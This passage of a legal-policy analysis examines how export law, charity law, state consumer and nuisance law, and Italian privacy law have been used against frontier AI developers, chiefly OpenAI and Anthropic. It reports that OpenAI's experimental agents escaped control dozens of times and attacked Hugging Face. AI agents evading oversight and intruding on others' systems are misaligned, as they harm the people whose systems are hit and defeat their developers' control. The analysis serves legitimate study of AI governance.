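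The argument for the shutdown is that the government faced a real security problem and had no better tool. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which another part of Commerce carries out. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), written from a security perspective, also criticizes the shutdown, but blames it on the lack of a trusted process for testing models and of milder remedies for the problems tests find. Officials who have only emergency controls and private pressure will use those. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued a similar one.

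Security concerns explain the government's conduct during the first weekend better than its conduct afterward. Officials may have needed to act before they could consult anyone, and publishing details of the bypass would have helped attackers. The government may also have good reason to keep its hacking tests classified. But none of these reasons requires it to hide which models the framework covers, how long a review may take or how a developer can object. A statute like the one that created drug approval normally sets out such rules, so developers now bear many of the burdens of licensing without its protections.

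The charge of licensing overstates what the law requires. No rule requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and a developer that refused early access would break no legal duty. But almost every frontier model has foreign users and foreign engineers, and after June a developer has to assume that a letter could arrive within days of a launch. In practice, this makes a request for early access little different from a requirement.

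Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Without such a statute, Commerce could still clarify its position under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use its temporary category for newly important items to publish a control with technical limits that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models concern the government, although BIS would still have to explain why remote use is an export.

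Even then, export law would remain an awkward way to prevent a catastrophe, because it depends on who the user is. Americans lost access to Fable in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A developer that learned to verify nationality could obey the same order and keep serving all citizens and permanent residents in the United States, including any who wanted to build a weapon. The law would also barely apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory staffed entirely by Americans, unless the escape sent the weights abroad.

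## State attorneys general and Italy's privacy regulator

The major questions doctrine limits the powers that federal officials can find in acts of Congress. It does not apply when state officials enforce state law or European regulators enforce European law. These officials also rely on general statutes, and some have obtained safety commitments or stopped a service without a law on frontier AI. But state judges can also be wary of broad claims, and federal law can displace state law. The FTC says its ban on deception sometimes does so.

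### Why two states could review OpenAI's restructuring

A charity has no owners, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or scattered to sue if its directors misuse its assets. The law has long made the attorney general responsible for bringing such suits. California's charity-supervision statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

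OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

This power mattered when OpenAI needed to change its structure. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary whose investors' returns were capped. In late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened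 a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Either could have delayed the plan or sued to stop it.

Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider the public interest. The attorneys general then negotiated over safety. In September 2025, after several deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, they told OpenAI in a letter that it and the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. That October, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

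### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains three main safety terms:

- **Priority of the mission.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- **A committee outside the company.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must give the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security.
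- **Power to halt releases.** The committee can require safety measures, and can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI must also make senior managers available to Bonta's office every quarter and give 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or ending the nonprofit's control. The San Francisco Superior Court can settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

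These terms fit catastrophic risk unusually well. A charity meant to benefit humanity has an obvious interest in not endangering it, so the attorneys general could ask for safety commitments without stretching the law. But they got those commitments by negotiating with OpenAI when it badly wanted something from them. They could not have forced the same terms on Google, Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controlled those companies.

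Bonta and Jennings acted under charity law, which lets them supervise how a nonprofit is governed, so they strengthened OpenAI's internal checks and did not set safety standards. The agreement gives the committee the power to halt a model but does not specify when it must use that power. It gives neither attorney general the power to halt a model or the right to advance notice of a dangerous training run.

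Directors who consider only OpenAI's mission can still approve a risky release, because they may sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds powerful AI before its rivals do. To show a breach, an attorney general would probably need evidence that the directors had really acted for money or had not taken reasonable care.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, counted 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal. A more skeptical critic, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The agreements do little to address that objection, since they require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board.

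### How the terms have worked since

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press soon after the deal that it largely confirmed the committee's existing powers. In the AP's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first major public test of the agreements. The agents were running on experimental models, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack. The committee's oversight of model development was more relevant. In a September update, Not For Private Gain argued that the agreements covered decisions about how to test the models, whether to supervise them and when to resume, and that the nonprofit was accountable for those decisions. OpenAI put its review of the incident under the committee's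 oversight.

In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee, which can stop a release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

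On September 28 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. The delay shows that OpenAI would hold back a model for safety reasons, but it is not evidence that the agreement made it do so.

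The attorneys general kept watching the company, but the agreement seems to have given them limited information about incidents. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on October 1. He later complained that OpenAI had answered with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

In November, Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. But his two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on charity law. They let him challenge the testing itself without proving what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

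### How state consumer laws differ from the FTC Act

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Many of these laws copy the FTC Act's wording but give enforcers stronger remedies. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice. The word "unlawful" allows the state to sue under this law over violations of other laws. Courts deciding what is "unfair" need not apply the three-part test that binds the FTC.

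California can also seek penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for them. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack were one violation, they would owe $85 million. A count based on the number of people misled could be far higher.

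Private parties can also sue under the California law if they have lost money or property. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November for four nonprofits, makes such a claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over loss-of-control incidents. The nonprofits will have to show a loss of their own. California's highest court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organization can count staff time it diverted to respond to a company's unfair practice.

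### From harm to users to loss of control

The states' early actions against AI developers concerned people who used the products. In August 2025, 45 attorneys general warned 12 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. In January 2026, Bonta began investigating sexual images that people had made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users from causes such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

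After the Hugging Face attack, some states addressed the risk that a developer could lose control of its models. In August, 15 attorneys general, nearly all Republicans, sent OpenAI a letter telling it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter was not binding, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena.

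Florida went furthest. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The suit alleged that OpenAI had concealed ChatGPT's dangers and marketed it as safe. On September 28 Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary order that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The motion refers to OpenAI's "potentially civilization-ending endeavors" (quoted in WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

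Florida's motion plainly aimed to prevent catastrophe, but its main statute is a poor fit for the most ambitious part of the order it sought. If OpenAI misled Floridians about ChatGPT, a court can tell it to stop making the claims or to add warnings. But a model still in training has not misled any customer, and a ban on deception gives a third party no standard for approving one. Florida also alleged negligence and public nuisance, which concern dangerous conduct more directly. Even so, its request resembles the hypothetical FTC license, with a judge in place of the agency. The major questions doctrine would not block the request, but a judge could still find that the remedy goes well beyond the wrong.

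The injunction's geographic reach is another problem. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the provision Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. An order confined to Florida might keep a model from Floridians without stopping anyone from training it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, but it could lift that pause whenever it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

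### California's nuisance claim

California is better placed, since OpenAI is based there. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also focuses on testing. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, promised the public strict controls and constant oversight, and then missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It quotes Christiano's warning of irreversible loss of control and argues that a future incident could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

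The deception claim covers what OpenAI told people about its tests, while the nuisance claim addresses the danger more directly. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people, so California does not have to identify a misled customer. A court can also order the company to remove the source of the harm. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. That is easier to defend than a claim that the harm outweighs the value of AI, and it suggests a narrower order, such as one requiring isolated test networks and constant monitoring.

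State courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product, and worried about judges making policy that belonged to the legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court had much the same concern in the power plant case, but the Oklahoma court did not rely on the major questions doctrine.

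OpenAI could use the Oklahoma reasoning to argue that California's legislature already set the duties of frontier developers in SB 53. California could answer that a disclosure law does not authorize unsafe tests. California's claim is also narrower than Oklahoma's, because it concerns OpenAI's own agents breaking into other people's computers, not the sale of a product that others misused.

### Italy stops ChatGPT

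Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster than any of the states. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law that covers nearly any handling of personal data and does not mention large language models. The GDPR expressly lets a regulator limit or ban data processing, so the Garante could restrict ChatGPT without a novel legal argument for that remedy if it had reason to think ChatGPT was breaking the law.

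On March 30, 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment information. The Garante gave four broader grounds:

- OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data.
- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
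- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- The service did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

OpenAI complied by cutting off access to ChatGPT in Italy, although the regulator had restricted something narrower than the whole service. Anthropic responded the same way three years later to the American export order on its models, which was also narrower than a full shutdown.

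In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice and state a valid legal basis for training on personal data. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask OpenAI to correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to ask users' ages, plan a stronger age check and run a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after about four weeks, with a fuller notice, an objection form and an age question. OpenAI said it could delete some inaccurate information but could not yet correct it reliably.

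The Garante's order did not address what OpenAI's models could do, although public debate that spring was partly about the dangers of more powerful systems. On March 22, eight days before the order, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. The order did not require OpenAI to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay a more powerful one, and OpenAI could meet the conditions without making any model less capable. A privacy regulator could hardly have demanded more on safety, because a model trained entirely on lawful data can be just as dangerous.

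The order addressed the harms the Garante was responsible for. People in Italy gained more control over their data, and OpenAI offered some of the new tools in other countries too. The order is therefore a good example of a general statute applying to a new product, but weak evidence that privacy law can manage catastrophic risk.

### The fine and the court's ruling

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had no adequate age check and had not notified the regulator of the March 2023 breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, and challenged it in court.

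The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment did not undo the changes OpenAI had made in 2023, because the company had complied with the Garante's emergency order without waiting for a judge. The Garante thus achieved more with that order, which no court reviewed, than with the fine for the same conduct. Commerce's order against Anthropic also secured promises before any court could rule on it, though the Garante, unlike Commerce, published its grounds and conditions.

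The Irish regulator, rather than the Garante, would probably lead a similar case today. When the Garante acted in 2023, OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so any national authority could proceed against it directly. OpenAI has since made Ireland its European base, which generally puts the Irish regulator in charge of cross-border cases.

European privacy law may also support a much stronger remedy than the one Italy used. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said an authority could in some cases order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. Such an order could remove a dangerous model from use, but only because the developer had processed data unlawfully. The developer could then train an equally dangerous replacement on lawfully processed data.
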